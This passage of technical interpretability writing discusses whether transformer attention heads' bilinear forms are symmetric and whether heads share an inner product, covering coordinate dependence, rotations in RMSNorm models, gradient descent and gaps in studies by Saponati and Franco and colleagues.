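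Whether a form is symmetric doesn't depend on the coordinates, but its symmetry score does. For B = [1 1; −1 1], the symmetric and antisymmetric parts have equal norms, so the score is 0. After the change of coordinates A = diag(1, 1/3), the form is [1 3; −3 9] and the score is 0.64. If B is invertible, one can instead use the eigenvalues of B^(-T) B. These don't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates turns the matrix into A (B^(-T) B) A^(-1) (derived here), which has the same eigenvalues. They are all 1 if B is symmetric and all −1 if it is antisymmetric. In this example they are i and −i.

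Directionality depends on the choice of axes as well as the inner product, because a rotation preserves the inner product but can change directionality. The columns of [1 0; 1 0] have norms √2 and 0, while both rows have norm 1. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns this matrix into [1 −1; 0 0], whose rows have norms √2 and 0 and whose columns both have norm 1. An RMSNorm model with its gains folded in can be rotated this way without changing its outputs, so directionality describes how a form lies relative to the stored axes. The result is still informative about training, since Adam treats the stored axes differently from other directions.

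The gradient argument also shows how training can introduce an inner product. A change of coordinates A turns the update x_i x_j^T into A x_i x_j^T A^T, but it turns B into A^(-T) B A^(-1). Adding a multiple of the update to B therefore requires an inner product to convert between them, and ordinary gradient descent uses the dot product. The symmetry argument still holds, because both transformations keep symmetric matrices symmetric. Gradient descent's use of the dot product could help explain why trained heads are arranged in special ways relative to it, even though their scores don't require it.

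Saponati and colleagues compute one matrix per layer by summing its heads' forms, but the model applies a separate softmax to each head. The sum can be symmetric even if none of the heads' forms is. For example, [0 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 0] add up to [0 1; 1 0]. The difference between encoders and decoders is therefore well replicated for whole layers, but it doesn't show that the heads in a layer share an inner product.

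### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested directly whether attention heads share an inner product, by fitting one M to the forms of many heads and comparing it with the dot product on other heads. None appears to have checked whether such an M is stable across layers or across training runs with different random seeds.

The experiments of Franco and colleagues come closest to testing whether heads share an inner product. If a single M gave sparser scores than the alternatives in nearly every head, this would suggest that heads share an inner product in a useful sense, because the features each head uses would be close to orthogonal under the same M. The existing results show sparsity under M = I, which is compatible with heads that use the dot product, with heads that share a somewhat different M, and with heads that each suit a different inner product that the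 dot product approximates fairly well.

Comparing these possibilities wouldn't require new models. Given a candidate M = G^T G, an analyst can multiply the activations by G and the query and key weights by G^(-1) on the right, then run the existing code for sparsity or for overlap between heads. The attention scores stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change of inner product. As in the held-out test described earlier, the analyst would need to choose M on one set of heads and prompts and test it on another.

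The evidence across random seeds is also incomplete, and nobody has yet shown that separate training runs lead heads to treat corresponding directions as orthogonal. Franco and colleagues found that features aligned with singular vectors across seeds, but only in the toy model, where the autoencoder uses the dot product in the same way in every run. Their measurements on Pythia follow one model through training. The contrast that Saponati and colleagues found recurs across many separately trained models, but it concerns the symmetry of whole layers.
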